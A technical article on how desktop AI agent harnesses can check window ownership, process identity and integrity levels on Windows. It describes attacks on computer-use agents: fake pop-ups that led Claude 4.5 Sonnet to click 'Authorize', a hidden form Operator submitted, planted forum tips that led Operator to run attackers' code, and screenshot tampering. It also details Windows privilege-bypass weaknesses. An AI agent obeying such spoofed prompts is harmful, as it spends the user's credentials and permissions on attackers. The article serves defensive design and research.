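# Which program drew this window? Window ownership and process identity as trust signals on Windows, macOS and Linux

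## What the agent sees and what the operating system knows

A desktop agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Software around the model sends it pictures of the screen, and the model replies with mouse clicks and keystrokes. The operating system usually records which running program created each window. This record, called window ownership, can help an agent tell a genuine prompt from the operating system from a picture of one.

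Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet program. Halfway through, a grey box appears in the screenshot with a padlock, a request for the user's password and an empty text field. The user has already given the agent the password for such requests. The box may be a system dialog (a prompt that the operating system shows), a window that another program opened, or an image on a web page. The agent has to decide whether to type the password, even though all three can produce the same pixels.

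Models try to judge where a window came from by its appearance, with uneven results. In one task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models had to remove two programs from the favourites bar of an Ubuntu desktop. Partway through, a pop-up appeared with a message that the system had blocked the change and a request to click "Authorize". Claude 4.5 Opus described it as potentially malicious and used the real menu instead. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took it for a security requirement and clicked. Each model did the same in all three of its runs, and over 50 such tasks Sonnet fell for 94% of the pop-ups and Opus for 44%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difficulty lies partly in the evidence available, since both models had only the same screenshot to tell them where the pop-up came from. Opus was right because something about the pop-up looked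 wrong, and a better imitation would remove that clue.

### The screenshot-and-click loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It captures the display and sends the model the image and the task. The model returns an action, such as a left click at (512, 742). The harness turns this into a real mouse event, captures the display again and sends back the new image. The loop runs until the model stops returning actions.

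Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, lists 17 tools for operating a computer. They take screenshots, zoom in, click, drag, scroll, type and wait. One reports the position of the mouse pointer, but none reports which program owns the window under it. The developer's application runs every action, so the developer can add that query without changing the model. OpenAI divides the work the same way. The developer supplies the code that reads the screen and performs the clicks, and the developer's application controls the session and its permissions.

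Claude gives coordinates in screenshot pixels, so a harness that shrinks its screenshots has to scale the coordinates back up before it clicks. An ownership check has to use the same scaled coordinates, or it will check a different spot from the one the harness clicks. Claude can also return several actions at once, such as a click followed by typing, with no screenshot between them. Anthropic advises developers who ask a human to confirm consequential actions to do so before each action in such a batch, and an ownership check should also run before each action.

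Checking each click is harder in the arrangement OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, where the model writes a short script that operates the mouse and keyboard. The harness receives the script, and the individual clicks happen while it runs. A check on each click therefore has to be inside the functions the script calls, and the sandbox has to stop the script from controlling the mouse any other way.

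Some harnesses also send the model an accessibility tree, the structured description of buttons and text fields that screen readers use. The tree does not establish where a prompt came from, because applications supply their own labels and a malicious one can label its window however it likes.

### Why pixels carry no record of their author

A running program is a process, and the operating system gives each process a number, the process ID (PID), which it can reuse after the process exits. To show something on screen, a process connects as a client to the display server, the program that manages windows and input. On Linux this is the X server or a Wayland compositor, on macOS the window server, and on Windows the window manager. The client requests a window and draws its contents, while the display server tracks the window's position, what covers it and which client requested it.

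Programs on a modern desktop usually draw off-screen rather than directly on the screen. According to Microsoft, each program since Windows Vista draws to an off-screen surface in video memory, and a system component called the Desktop Window Manager renders these surfaces into one desktop image. Each top-level window has one surface, according to Microsoft's magazine for developers. *Programmatic Update*, a slide from a talk on the X server, outlines the same scheme for Linux, with a "compositing manager" that draws the screen from the off-screen contents.

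Until the last step, the system stores each window's image separately and keeps a record of which window it belongs to. Merging the images discards that record. A screenshot copies the merged image, so it contains each pixel's colour but not the window it came from. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces a whole class of attacks to this loss. The agent takes in the entire desktop as one picture and cannot check the origin of anything in it, so a fake system dialog on a web page looks like part of the operating system. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, reached a similar view after attacking OpenAI's Operator and several unnamed agents. They consider the failure to track where input comes from an architectural flaw, which a better model would not by itself fix.

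### Three links from a pixel to a program

The harness can recover part of what the screenshot lost. To do so for the password prompt, it has to establish three links.

The harness first matches pixels to a window. It takes a point inside the grey box, normally where the model wants to click, and checks which window would receive a click there. This check is called a hit test. The result may not be the window the model saw, because windows overlap, and some are transparent or let clicks pass through to whatever lies beneath.

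The window owner is the process that the operating system or display server has recorded as the window's creator, and the harness usually gets it as a PID. That PID is more trustworthy on systems that fill in the record themselves than on those that let the client write it.

The last step is to match the process to a known program. A PID is only a number, and a program's name is weak evidence because anyone can give a malicious file a respectable name. The harness needs to identify the program by its file path, the package that installed it or its code signature. A code signature is a cryptographic mark that lets the system check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. The harness can then check the program against a list of those that legitimately ask for passwords on that system.

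Suppose the harness traces the point in the grey box to a window, the window to process 4312, and the process to an unsigned file in the downloads folder. The operating system does not run its password prompts from there, so the harness should stop the agent from typing. If the trace instead ends at the system's own authentication program, with the vendor's signature intact, the prompt is probably genuine. An error at any step makes the result unreliable. For example, if the hit test returned the wrong window, a valid signature is no evidence about the prompt. If the harness cannot complete the trace, it should treat the window's owner as unknown.

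The query also has to go to the right machine. Anthropic's reference setup runs the agent's desktop on a virtual X11 display inside a container, an isolated environment on a host computer. The display server inside the container tracks the windows there, while the host has at most a viewer that displays them all. An agent that works through a remote desktop program has the same problem, because every dialog on the remote computer appears inside one local window with one local owner.

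Even a complete chain does not establish who wrote the text inside the window, because browsers, mail programs and document viewers display material written by other people. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) describes a message that uses a picture to imitate the mail program's own password prompt and places working input fields over it. An ownership check on that prompt succeeds even though the sender wrote it, because the window belongs to the mail program, the process is the genuine program and the signature is valid.

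### Three attackers

How far ownership data can help depends on what the attacker already controls.

A content attacker has no code on the machine and controls only something the agent will see, such as a web page, document or message. Jones and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can shape what the agent reads but cannot tamper with the agent's platform or the model. The content can appear on an ordinary site. For example, the attacks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) use advertising banners to show fake pop-ups.

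Window ownership helps identify a fake system dialog from a content attacker. The dialog appears inside a window owned by the browser, and the operating system does not draw its password prompts there. A harness can therefore treat anything in a browser window as coming at best from the browser, not from the operating system.

The rule does not separate the browser's own prompts from a page's imitation of them, and it is no help when the deception stays within one page. In one test by Jones and colleagues, a button with the label "Enter the blog" lay exactly over a hidden payment form from another site. Operator clicked it and submitted the form. Both the button and the form were in the browser's window, so an ownership check would have returned the same unremarkable answer for either. (OpenAI has since put mitigations in place.)

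A malicious application runs as the same user, without administrator rights. According to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), the user may install it, or it may arrive through a compromised software component or a careless click. It can open windows of any size and appearance over anything that ordinary programs show. Ownership data helps most against this attacker, because a window it opens can normally be traced to its own process. The attacker can respond by acting through another program or by changing the screen between the ownership check and the agent's click. How well either works depends on the operating system.

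Xu also counts a malicious browser extension as a means of attack. An extension is code on the machine, but what it adds to a page appears in the browser's window, so an ownership check cannot distinguish it from a content attacker.

An attacker with administrator rights can replace programs, alter the harness and change the answers it receives. The harness cannot rely on ownership data in this case, because the attacker may control the software that reports it. Current operating systems protect some of their own components even from administrators, but an ordinary harness lacks that protection.

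An attacker can move from one of these positions to another. A content attacker can become a malicious application with the agent's help. Jones and colleagues planted a tip in a forum post that led Operator, step by step, to install a web-based editor and save files that together ran the attackers' code inside Operator's container. A malicious application may not need administrator rights to corrupt the harness if the harness keeps its files where the user's other programs can write. Xu assumes in the threat model that this can't happen, but a builder has to ensure that it can't.

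*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who has compromised the harness needs only eight lines of code to swap the pictures of two buttons before the model receives the screenshot. The model would aim at "Acknowledge Alert" and hit "Admin: Reset Credentials". Both buttons were part of the same dashboard, so even a truthful report of the window's owner would not have revealed the swap.

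### The confused deputy problem

A malicious application already runs with the user's rights, but by deceiving an agent it can also use any powers that the agent has and the application lacks. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a story Hardy published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*.

In the story, a company sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, stored usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which to use for a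 given file.

An agent is in much the same position. It takes its task from the user and its cues from a screen that strangers can write on, and it acts on both with the same broad powers. *TClone* (Huang, Asch et al., 2026) reports that a typical desktop exposes browser cookies, access keys for other machines, personal files and internal company services to an agent. The paper also found that a set of standard desktop tasks accessed only a tiny fraction of the more than 100,000 files available on the machine.

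A malicious application can often read the user's files for itself, so for those the agent adds little. The agent is worth deceiving for what someone has granted to it in particular:

- macOS gives permission to record the screen or control other programs to individual applications, and an agent's harness often needs both.
- Developers may put a login in the model's prompt. Anthropic explains how to do so, and warns that using applications that require a login makes a bad outcome from injected instructions more likely.
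- Users approve agents for particular tasks, and in some current products for particular applications.
- Agents with system-level access on Windows can obtain administrator rights, take passwords out of the system's store and reconfigure the firewall, according to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). The same work points out that legitimate administration uses the same tools, which makes abuse hard to spot.

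For a content attacker the prize is larger still, because without the agent it has no powers on the machine at all.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies two differences between an agent and Hardy's compiler that matter for the defence. The compiler followed fixed rules, while an agent's decision depends on its prompt and on chance. The compiler also received the hostile request as an explicit instruction, while an agent encounters it as content in a document or message. Both differences are reasons to put the ownership check in the harness, where its result does not depend on how persuasive a dialog looks to the model.

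Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. With one token for the statistics file and another for the user's output, the compiler could not have accidentally used the company's authority on the user's behalf. A click has no such token. Liu and colleagues observe that a command to click at (450, 320) has no meaning without the screenshot, and that ordinary access rules cannot interpret it. The harness can supply some of the missing meaning by attaching an expected owner to the click, so that the password goes into the grey box only if the box belongs to the system's authentication program.

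## Finding a window's owner on Windows

Windows normally fills in the ownership record itself, and any ordinary program can read it. The hit test gives the harness a window handle, the number Windows uses to identify a window. The harness then makes up to five calls to find a program whose publisher it can check.

| Call | Result | What the harness needs |
|---|---|---|
| GetWindowThreadProcessId | The PID of the window's recorded owner | A window handle |
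| OpenProcess | A handle to that process | The right to query limited information about it |
| QueryFullProcessImageNameW | The full path of the program's executable file | The process handle |
| GetPackageFullName | The name, version and publisher code of the installed package, or an error if there is none | The process handle |
| WinVerifyTrust | Zero if the file's signature is valid, otherwise an error code | Permission to read the file |

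### From window to process

According to Microsoft's *GetWindowThreadProcessId function (winuser.h)*, the function returns the ID of the thread (a line of execution inside a process) that created the window. It also supplies the PID if the caller provides a variable to hold it. The harness needs no rights over the process, so the call also works on the windows of more privileged programs.

If the window handle is invalid, perhaps because the window has just closed, the function returns zero and leaves the variable unchanged. A harness that ignores the zero may then check an old PID, such as the one for the last window it looked at. A source file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, avoids this by stopping if either ID is zero.

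OpenProcess turns the PID into a process handle, a reference that carries particular rights over the process. The call often fails because programmers request too many rights. In *Why does OpenProcess return access denied, even if I enable debug privilege?* (2015), the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen answers customers who only wanted a process's start time but had requested every available right, including the right to change the process's permissions. The PROCESS_QUERY_LIMITED_INFORMATION right is enough to get the start time, path and package name.

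A process can exit between these two calls, and another process can then receive its PID. To rule this out, the harness can call GetWindowThreadProcessId again once it has the process handle. Windows does not reuse a PID while someone holds a handle to the process, so if the second PID matches the first, the handle refers to the window's current owner.

### Querying an elevated process

A system dialog may belong to a process with more rights than the harness. Windows ranks processes by integrity level. Most programs run at medium, and elevated programs, those the user has granted administrator rights, run at high. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* confirms that a lower-ranked process can open a higher-ranked one to query limited information, wait for it to finish or terminate it. The lower-ranked process cannot write to the other's memory or read it,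 and that memory may contain passwords.

In *Reading Your Way Around UAC Part 1* (2017), the security researcher James Forshaw used an ordinary process to open an elevated copy of Microsoft's management console and received exactly those three rights. The integrity rule only sets the maximum, and the target's access list must also grant the rights. Forshaw found that elevated processes grant them to the group for the user's logon session, which also includes the user's ordinary programs. According to Microsoft (2012), this is deliberate, so that users can end a program they have elevated without another elevation prompt.

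An ordinary harness can therefore usually find the path of an elevated program on the same desktop. It is less certain to find the path of a system service. Microsoft lists the same three rights as the most a lower-ranked process can get, but services run under other accounts, and their access lists may not include the user.

Administrator Protection, a newer Windows 11 feature, may also change the answer. It runs elevated programs under a hidden, separate account, and Google's security research team, Project Zero, found that every elevated process gets a new logon session. Forshaw's result depended on a group that ordinary and elevated programs shared, so a builder should repeat the measurement with the feature turned on. In January 2026 Microsoft added a note to *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) saying that it had disabled the feature because of a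 reliability problem and would re-enable it in an upcoming release.

If Windows refuses the query, the harness has a PID but can't identify the program, so it should treat the owner as unknown. Running the harness as administrator would prevent most refusals but would also give a deceived agent far more power.

### From process to program identity

Microsoft's *QueryFullProcessImageNameW function (winbase.h)* describes two formats for a process's executable path. One begins with a drive letter, and the other, the native format, identifies the storage volume directly. Windows looks up drive letters separately for each logon session, and Project Zero notes that a program can redirect even the C: drive for its own session. A malicious application usually shares a session with the harness. If the harness opens a path that begins with C: to check the signature, it may therefore examine a different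 file from the one the process is running, a problem the native format avoids.

The harness should compare the whole path, not just the file name, with the one it expects. Even the folder is weaker evidence than it looks. Windows relies partly on the folder when it grants UIAccess, a flag that lets accessibility programs such as screen readers control the windows of higher-ranked programs. It checks that the executable requests the flag, is signed with a certificate the machine trusts, and sits in a folder where only administrators can write. Project Zero (2026) found several ways for a hostile program to pass these checks.

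One weakness was that the signature could use any trusted certificate, not just one from Microsoft or a known maker of accessibility software, and Project Zero considers code-signing certificates fairly easy to get. A harness that only checks whether a signature is valid has the same weakness. It must also check that the signer is the program's expected publisher.

The folder rule also failed, because a hostile program could get into a protected location through the normal installer. By default, Windows 11 lets users install signed app packages without administrator rights, and the installer puts them in a folder under Program Files, which the test counted as secure. Microsoft has since excluded that folder.

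In a third case, Windows worked out which file a path really led to and approved that file, but then started the program using the original path. Between those steps, an attacker could change where the path led. The same mistake is easy to make in a harness that gets the path from one call, checks the signature with another and looks up the program in its list by some other means. All three steps should refer to the same file.

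Signature checks can also reject genuine programs. Microsoft keeps the signatures for many of Windows's own executables in separate catalogue files, so a check that looks only inside an executable will report it as unsigned. The builder has to include the catalogues in the check, or the harness will block dialogs it is supposed to recognise.

For packaged apps, including those from the Microsoft Store, the package identity is more convenient than the path. The path includes the version number, so it changes with every update, while the package's name and publisher code stay the same. Windows takes this identity from the installed package, not from anything the window displays.

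### Packaged apps and ApplicationFrameHost

The recorded owner can be a genuine Windows program that didn't draw the window's contents. For many packaged apps, a shared system program called ApplicationFrameHost.exe creates the outer frame, including the title bar and buttons, and the app draws in a child window inside it. A lookup that starts from the frame returns ApplicationFrameHost.exe for every such app.

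Chromium's screen-capture code has to deal with this because it needs to find the main process behind a window. The following example, with invented PIDs, shows how its method works when an agent is about to change a security option in what appears to be the Windows Settings app.

1. The harness takes the handle of the top-level window and calls GetWindowThreadProcessId, which returns PID 5120.
2. It opens process 5120 with the limited right and reads the path. The file is ApplicationFrameHost.exe in the System32 folder. Chromium checks both the name and the folder, so a file with the same name somewhere else does not count as the frame host.
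3. The harness searches the frame's child windows for one whose class name is Windows.UI.Core.CoreWindow. (A class name is a label for a type of window.)
4. It calls GetWindowThreadProcessId on that child and gets PID 7316.

Chromium stops there because it only needs the PID. The harness also has to open process 7316 and check its path, package and signature. If they match those of Microsoft's Settings app, the harness can allow the click.

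A hostile packaged app could use the title "Settings" and a copy of the gear icon. Steps 1 and 2 would produce the same results as for the real Settings app, and a harness that accepted any window belonging to ApplicationFrameHost.exe would approve the click. Only the process that owns the child window would distinguish the two apps, so ApplicationFrameHost.exe should never be on a list of trusted owners.

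If Chromium finds no child of the right class, it returns no PID, and a harness should treat the owner as unknown in that case too. Chromium accepts the first child with the expected class name. That is reasonable for screen capture, but a program can choose its own class names, so a security check also needs to confirm that the child contains the point the model is about to click.

### Console windows and the other meaning of "owner"

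Command-line programs usually have no window of their own. A separate program, the console host, opens a window and draws their text. The console host can then change the window's ownership record to give the PID of the command-line program. GetWindowThreadProcessId returns that PID, although it is documented as returning the PID of the process that created the window.

*Give the root PID ownership of the pseudoconsole window* (Howett, 2022) extended this practice to another kind of console window. Howett made the change while investigating a fault in Get-Credential, a PowerShell command that asks for a user name and password. The code first looks for the root process, the program the console session began with, to make it the window's owner. If there is none, it picks the oldest process still attached to the console, and if that also fails, it leaves the console host as the owner. So if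 a user opens PowerShell and PowerShell runs another program, PowerShell is still the recorded owner, even if the other program wrote the text on the screen.

The newer Windows Terminal works through a pseudoconsole, which passes text to the terminal as a stream. According to Microsoft's *GetConsoleWindow function*, a command-line program in a pseudoconsole gets a window handle that works only for messages, and Windows does not display that window. The visible window belongs to Windows Terminal, so an ownership check on it identifies the terminal, however many programs are running in its tabs.

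In both arrangements, ownership can't distinguish a genuine command's password request from the same words printed by a script. Howett also says that a console host can change the owner of any window. Console hosts ordinarily run with the user's own rights, so the recorded owner of a console window is weaker evidence than that of other windows. A cautiously designed harness would never type stored passwords into consoles.

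In Windows programming, a window's "owner" can also mean another window that it stays in front of, as a dialog stays in front of its document. A builder who looks up this owner window is querying the wrong thing, because the two windows can belong to different programs. *Enable the Terminal to tell ConPTY who the owner is* (Griese, 2022) made the terminal's window the owner of a hidden window in the console host, so that message boxes from command-line programs would work. A program can also change its window's owner window later, as the code in Microsoft's *Avoid focus loops in ConPTY* does. A fake prompt attached to a trusted program's window still belongs to the process that opened it, and GetWindowThreadProcessId returns that process's ID.

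### Clues that prove nothing

Several other properties of a window look like evidence of its origin, but the program that opens the window can choose them.

A program chooses its window's title and icon, so it can call the window "Windows Security" and give it a shield. The class name, which automation scripts often use to find a particular dialog, is also text in the program's own code. In Howett's patch, the console host registers the class name "PseudoConsoleWindow", and any other program could register the same name.

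The application user model ID is a string that the taskbar uses to group windows under one button. An ordinary desktop program can set it for its whole process or for a single window, so a malicious application can group its window with another program's. This ID is easy to confuse with the package identity, which comes from the installed package and which the harness reads through the process handle.

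Chen writes in Microsoft's *Not even getting to the airtight hatchway* that the parent process ID "is not a security feature," so a builder can't assume that a program started by Windows itself is more trustworthy than one started by a download. Any program can have File Explorer or the task scheduler start another program, which then has a Windows component as its parent. The parent can also exit before its child, and Windows can then reuse its PID for an unrelated process.

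Chromium does use parent processes, but to find an application's main process. It starts from the window's process and moves up through the parents as long as they run the same executable. A wrong result would only affect which process Chromium associates with a captured window. A harness doesn't need this step, because all the processes in such a chain have the same path.

These properties can still help reveal a problem. If a window is titled "Windows Security" but its owner is an unsigned program in the downloads folder, that mismatch is a good reason to stop and alert the user.

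### The right program running the wrong code

Even if every step succeeds, the harness has only established which executable file the process started from. In *You can't even trust the identity of the calling executable* (2006), Chen responds to programmers who wanted to base a security decision on which program was calling their code. Chen objects that an attacker can inject code into the expected program and act from inside it. Caller ID has the same limit, since it can correctly show whose phone is calling even if the caller has broken into the house.

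The argument is strongest for programs that run at the same integrity level as the attacker. A malicious application running as the user can often write to the memory of the user's other ordinary programs. It could, for example, open a password prompt from inside a genuine, correctly signed application, and that application would pass both the path and signature checks. WinVerifyTrust examines the file on disk, but the injected code exists only in memory.

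Injecting code into a higher-ranked process is harder, because the integrity rule stops the attacker from writing to its memory or starting threads in it. But an attacker may be able to get the program itself to load hostile code. Project Zero found that the Windows On-Screen Keyboard, which runs at high integrity, located one of its code libraries through a setting that the ordinary user could change. An earlier public attack on Microsoft's Quick Assist exploited a similar dependence. In both cases, a genuine Microsoft program in its proper folder ran someone else's code. Microsoft has fixed the problems Project Zero reported.

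An identity check can protect a desktop agent from the many attackers who cannot inject code, so Chen's conclusion that checking the caller's identity makes a program no safer is too strong here. A web page that imitates a password prompt has no access to other processes, and a simple malicious application may open its own window and rely on its appearance. The check catches both. Against an attacker who can inject code, a mismatch is still good evidence of deception, but a match only shows which program the attacker would have had to take over. An attacker may not need to inject anything, because some signed Windows programs will display text that another program supplies.

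### GetProcessHandleFromHwnd

The Windows function GetProcessHandleFromHwnd appears to do half of this work in one step, by taking a window handle and returning a handle to the process that owns the window. Microsoft's *GetProcessHandleFromHwnd function* lists the rights that come with the process handle, including reading and writing the process's memory. An ownership check needs neither right, and for several years the function gave them to programs that should not have had them.

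Project Zero traced the function back to Windows Vista, which introduced it as a convenience for accessibility programs. It first tried to open the process in the ordinary way. If that failed, it had the target process run a small piece of code that opened a handle and sent it back. Because the target opened the handle itself, the usual limits on what one process may do to another still applied.

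In version 1803 of Windows 10, Microsoft moved the work into the kernel. The new version checked the caller's integrity level and then opened the target without the normal access check. A program could get whatever rights it requested over any process on the same desktop that had a window and an integrity level no higher than its own. This included protected processes, which Windows shields even from administrators. With the UIAccess flag, a program could also reach processes at higher integrity levels. The window requirement was a weak restriction, because some Windows components create invisible windows for passing messages, and developers may not know their program has one.

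Microsoft fixed the UIAccess part, which is catalogued as CVE-2023-41772. Wiz's *CVE-2023-41772* gives the disclosure date as October 10, 2023 and the severity as 7.8 out of 10. After the fix, a caller that relied on UIAccess to reach a higher-ranked process had to pass the normal access check, and the function limited the rights any caller could request. A program of equal or higher rank could still skip the check, so protected processes remained exposed.

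Windows 11 24H2 closed most of the remaining gap. The function now opens a protected process only if the caller has matching protection, and a newer version of the code rejects any caller without UIAccess. Microsoft can enable the UIAccess requirement on some machines and not others. Project Zero found it enabled on its test system but could not be sure it was enabled everywhere. Project Zero expects the older behaviour to remain in Windows 10 permanently.

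Microsoft's documentation still describes something close to the Vista version of the function. For example, it says the function succeeds only when both processes run as the same user, but Project Zero found that this is no longer true. A developer who relied on the page would misjudge both who can use the function and what it allows.

A harness has no reason to call it, because GetWindowThreadProcessId and a handle with the limited right also identify the window's owner, and that handle only allows reading basic facts about the process. On current versions of Windows 11, calling it would probably require UIAccess, which would let a deceived agent act on elevated windows that are otherwise closed to it. The handle it returns would also let the harness write to other programs' memory, and anyone who took over the harness would inherit that access.

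## What Windows integrity levels and the secure desktop add

A file path or a signature identifies the program behind a window. The harness can also check the program's integrity level, which indicates how much power Windows has granted the program. Windows stores the level in the process's access token, its record of the process's rights, and an ordinary program cannot raise its own level. By default, Windows shows elevation prompts, which ask the user to approve administrator rights, on a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot capture.

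### Integrity levels and shatter attacks

Windows programs control windows largely by sending them messages, for example to change the text in a box or report a key press. Before Windows Vista, any process on the user's desktop could send messages to any other process's windows. This was dangerous when a more powerful program opened a window there. Google Project Zero explains that a limited user could operate a window belonging to SYSTEM, Windows's most powerful built-in account, and potentially gain its rights. This was called a shatter attack. Developers usually fixed it by removing the windows from their privileged programs.

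That remedy did not suit Vista, which deliberately put ordinary and elevated programs on the same desktop. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), under which even an administrator's programs start with standard rights and need the user's consent to get more. In Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012), Raymond Chen describes how, without further protection, an attacker could wait for the user to elevate a command prompt and then operate it from another program. To address this, Microsoft added User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), which uses integrity levels to decide which programs may control which windows.

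A process's integrity level is a number, normally inherited from its parent process. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, low is 4,096, medium 8,192, high 12,288 and system 16,384. Windows also assigns some values between these four, so a harness should check whether a level is higher or lower than one of them, not whether it matches exactly. To read the level, the harness opens the window owner's process, opens that process's token and calls GetTokenInformation.

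### The UIPI comparison

Project Zero reconstructed the comparison from the code of Windows 11 24H2. Windows compares the process that wants to act (the caller) with the process that owns the window (the target):

1. If the target is a protected process, the caller must have the same protection level. Otherwise the comparison fails.
2. If the caller's integrity level is higher, the comparison passes.
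3. If the caller's level is lower, it fails.
4. If the levels are equal, it passes unless both processes are in AppContainers, the sandboxes Windows uses for many packaged apps, and the two sandboxes are different.

Because the first step comes before the comparison of levels, it also applies to callers that rank above the target.

| Caller | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, medium | Elevated management console, high | Fails at step 3 |
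| Elevated installer, high | Harness, medium | Passes at step 2 |
| Malicious application, medium | Harness, medium | Passes at step 4 |
| Elevated tool, high | Protected process, medium | Fails at step 1 |

The third pair matters for any harness that asks the user to confirm actions. If the confirmation appears in an ordinary window, a malicious application at the same integrity level can press "Approve" itself. A builder can prevent this by running the confirmation in a separate process at a higher integrity level and leaving the part that controls the mouse at the lower one.

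Microsoft notes that when UIPI blocks a window message, the function that sent it can report success even though the message was dropped. A harness that operates windows by sending messages could therefore record a successful click on the management console when nothing happened. The model would then receive an unchanged screenshot and might try again or look for another way to do the task. The harness should instead compare integrity levels before acting and tell the model when it can't operate the window.

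UIPI has some deliberate gaps. For example, a lower-ranked program can generally still request a window's text. Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista* adds that a higher-ranked program can choose to accept particular messages from lower-ranked ones. Programs at different levels also share the clipboard, so a malicious application may be able to read a password that a harness copies to paste into a trusted window.

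### What the level says about a window

UIPI limits control over windows but not what a program may draw in its own. A medium-integrity program can open a black window, title it "Administrator: Command Prompt" and copy the rest of the real prompt's design. The harness can catch this crude fake by reading the integrity level of the process that owns the window, because a real elevated command prompt runs at high integrity.

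The integrity level doesn't distinguish between programs that share it. The user's browser, password manager and office software normally run at medium, and so does a malicious application that the user has just opened. File Explorer also runs at medium, so a harness that expected a high level from every part of Windows would reject many genuine dialogs.

A high integrity level also doesn't mean that a window is trustworthy. The user may have elevated a malicious installer, or a program may have elevated itself without asking. UACMe, a public collection of UAC bypasses, lists 81 techniques for gaining administrator rights, according to Project Zero. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but others still work silently on current versions of Windows 11. If an administrator has turned UAC off, the level is even less informative, because all of that administrator's ordinary programs run at high integrity.

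A harness may read an integrity level correctly but from the wrong program's window. According to Microsoft's design document, a program with fewer rights can paint over the window of a program with more. An attacker could get the same effect with a transparent overlay that lets clicks pass through. The hit test would find the elevated window underneath, so the harness would read a high integrity level even though the malicious application had drawn the text the model was responding to.

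The integrity level is therefore most useful as a consistency check alongside program identity. If a particular Microsoft tool should be running elevated, a harness can require both the right signature and a high integrity level, and stop if either is missing.

### UIAccess and the harness's dilemma

UIPI stopped screen readers and similar software running at medium integrity from operating elevated windows or fully reading their contents. Microsoft added the UIAccess flag to lift many of these restrictions. An ordinary program cannot set the flag, so a Windows service sets it when starting the accessibility program. Windows shows no consent prompt when this happens, because some users could not answer it without the program they were trying to start.

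Chen's article explains why the service checks a program's manifest, signature and folder. If a request in the manifest (a description embedded in the executable) were enough, all malware would include one. The signature identifies the publisher to a certificate authority, which can later revoke the certificate. The folder rule stops an attacker from putting a hostile code library next to the program, where the program might load it.

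The folder requirement is on by default. An administrator can waive it, but not the signature check, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*. Waiving the folder requirement to make one harness easier to install would weaken protection for every UIAccess program on the machine.

A program with the UIAccess flag can bring its window to the front, send mouse and keyboard input to any application, and read what the user types into programs at every integrity level. It also gets a higher integrity level itself. If an administrator starts it from an ordinary session, Windows normally runs it at high integrity. For a standard user, Windows adds 16 to the integrity level of the process that requested it, up to a maximum of high.

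Without UIAccess, an agent can see an elevated window but not operate it. A harness builder can remove that limit by granting UIAccess, but this also lets anyone who deceives the agent operate the window through it. If a web page persuades the agent to type one line into an elevated command prompt, that line will run with administrator rights. The transparent overlay also becomes more dangerous, because UIPI would block a medium-integrity harness's click on the elevated window underneath unless the harness had UIAccess.

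The higher integrity level gives the harness some protection, since programs at medium integrity cannot write to its memory. But many harnesses load scripts, extensions and settings from the user's own folders, which a malicious application can change. A harness with UIAccess could easily have the same flaw as the On-Screen Keyboard.

For most agents, the flag is not worth the risk. The harness can pause and leave the elevated window to the user. If an agent must perform administrative tasks, a safer design is a small separate program that accepts a few specific requests, such as installing an approved update, loads nothing from the user's folders, and does not need general control of the mouse.

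### Administrator Protection

UAC's weaknesses come partly from its design. An administrator's ordinary and elevated programs run under the same account, so they share files and settings that malware can alter. Windows 7 began elevating selected Microsoft programs automatically, which reduced prompts but gave attackers programs to misuse. Microsoft came to classify UAC as a security feature, not a security boundary, and stopped prioritizing fixes for silent bypasses.

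Administrator Protection removes automatic elevation from Windows. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the user must approve every administrative operation, with Windows Hello (the system's PIN, face or fingerprint check) built into the process. Windows then creates a token for a hidden administrator account and destroys it when the elevated program exits.

James Forshaw of Project Zero examined the feature before its release, after Microsoft asked for help finding problems. He found nine ways to get administrator rights without showing the user a prompt. Five came from how Windows implemented UIAccess.

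In the version he tested, UIAccess programs ran under the user's ordinary account and elevated programs ran under the hidden account, but both ran at high integrity. UIPI compares integrity levels and ignores accounts, so it treated the two as equals. An attacker who got code into a UIAccess program could take over an elevated program that had a window, even an invisible one. Several older weaknesses made it possible to get that code in. Some were already public, but Microsoft had not treated them as urgent because they only bypassed UAC.

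Microsoft has fixed all nine. It also changed the design so that UIAccess programs now run with a restricted version of the hidden administrator's token and no longer share the user's files and settings. A harness with UIAccess probably could not count on finding the user's saved settings in the usual places. Google Project Zero warns that an attacker who can run code in any high-integrity process can still use that process to bypass Administrator Protection. *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-42829, which let a local attacker with few rights bypass the feature without any action by the user. It rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists an official fix.

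The release has been slow. After disabling the feature in December 2025, Microsoft began re-enabling it in test builds in March 2026, according to its *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). The public rollout began with an optional update described in *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). *What is new in Windows 11 for August 2026* (2026) lists the feature among those due in the September security update. The feature is available for the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11 but is off by default. Microsoft does not yet support it on Windows 365 Cloud PCs, Azure Virtual Desktop hosts or Windows Server, which rules out some machines where companies might run agents.

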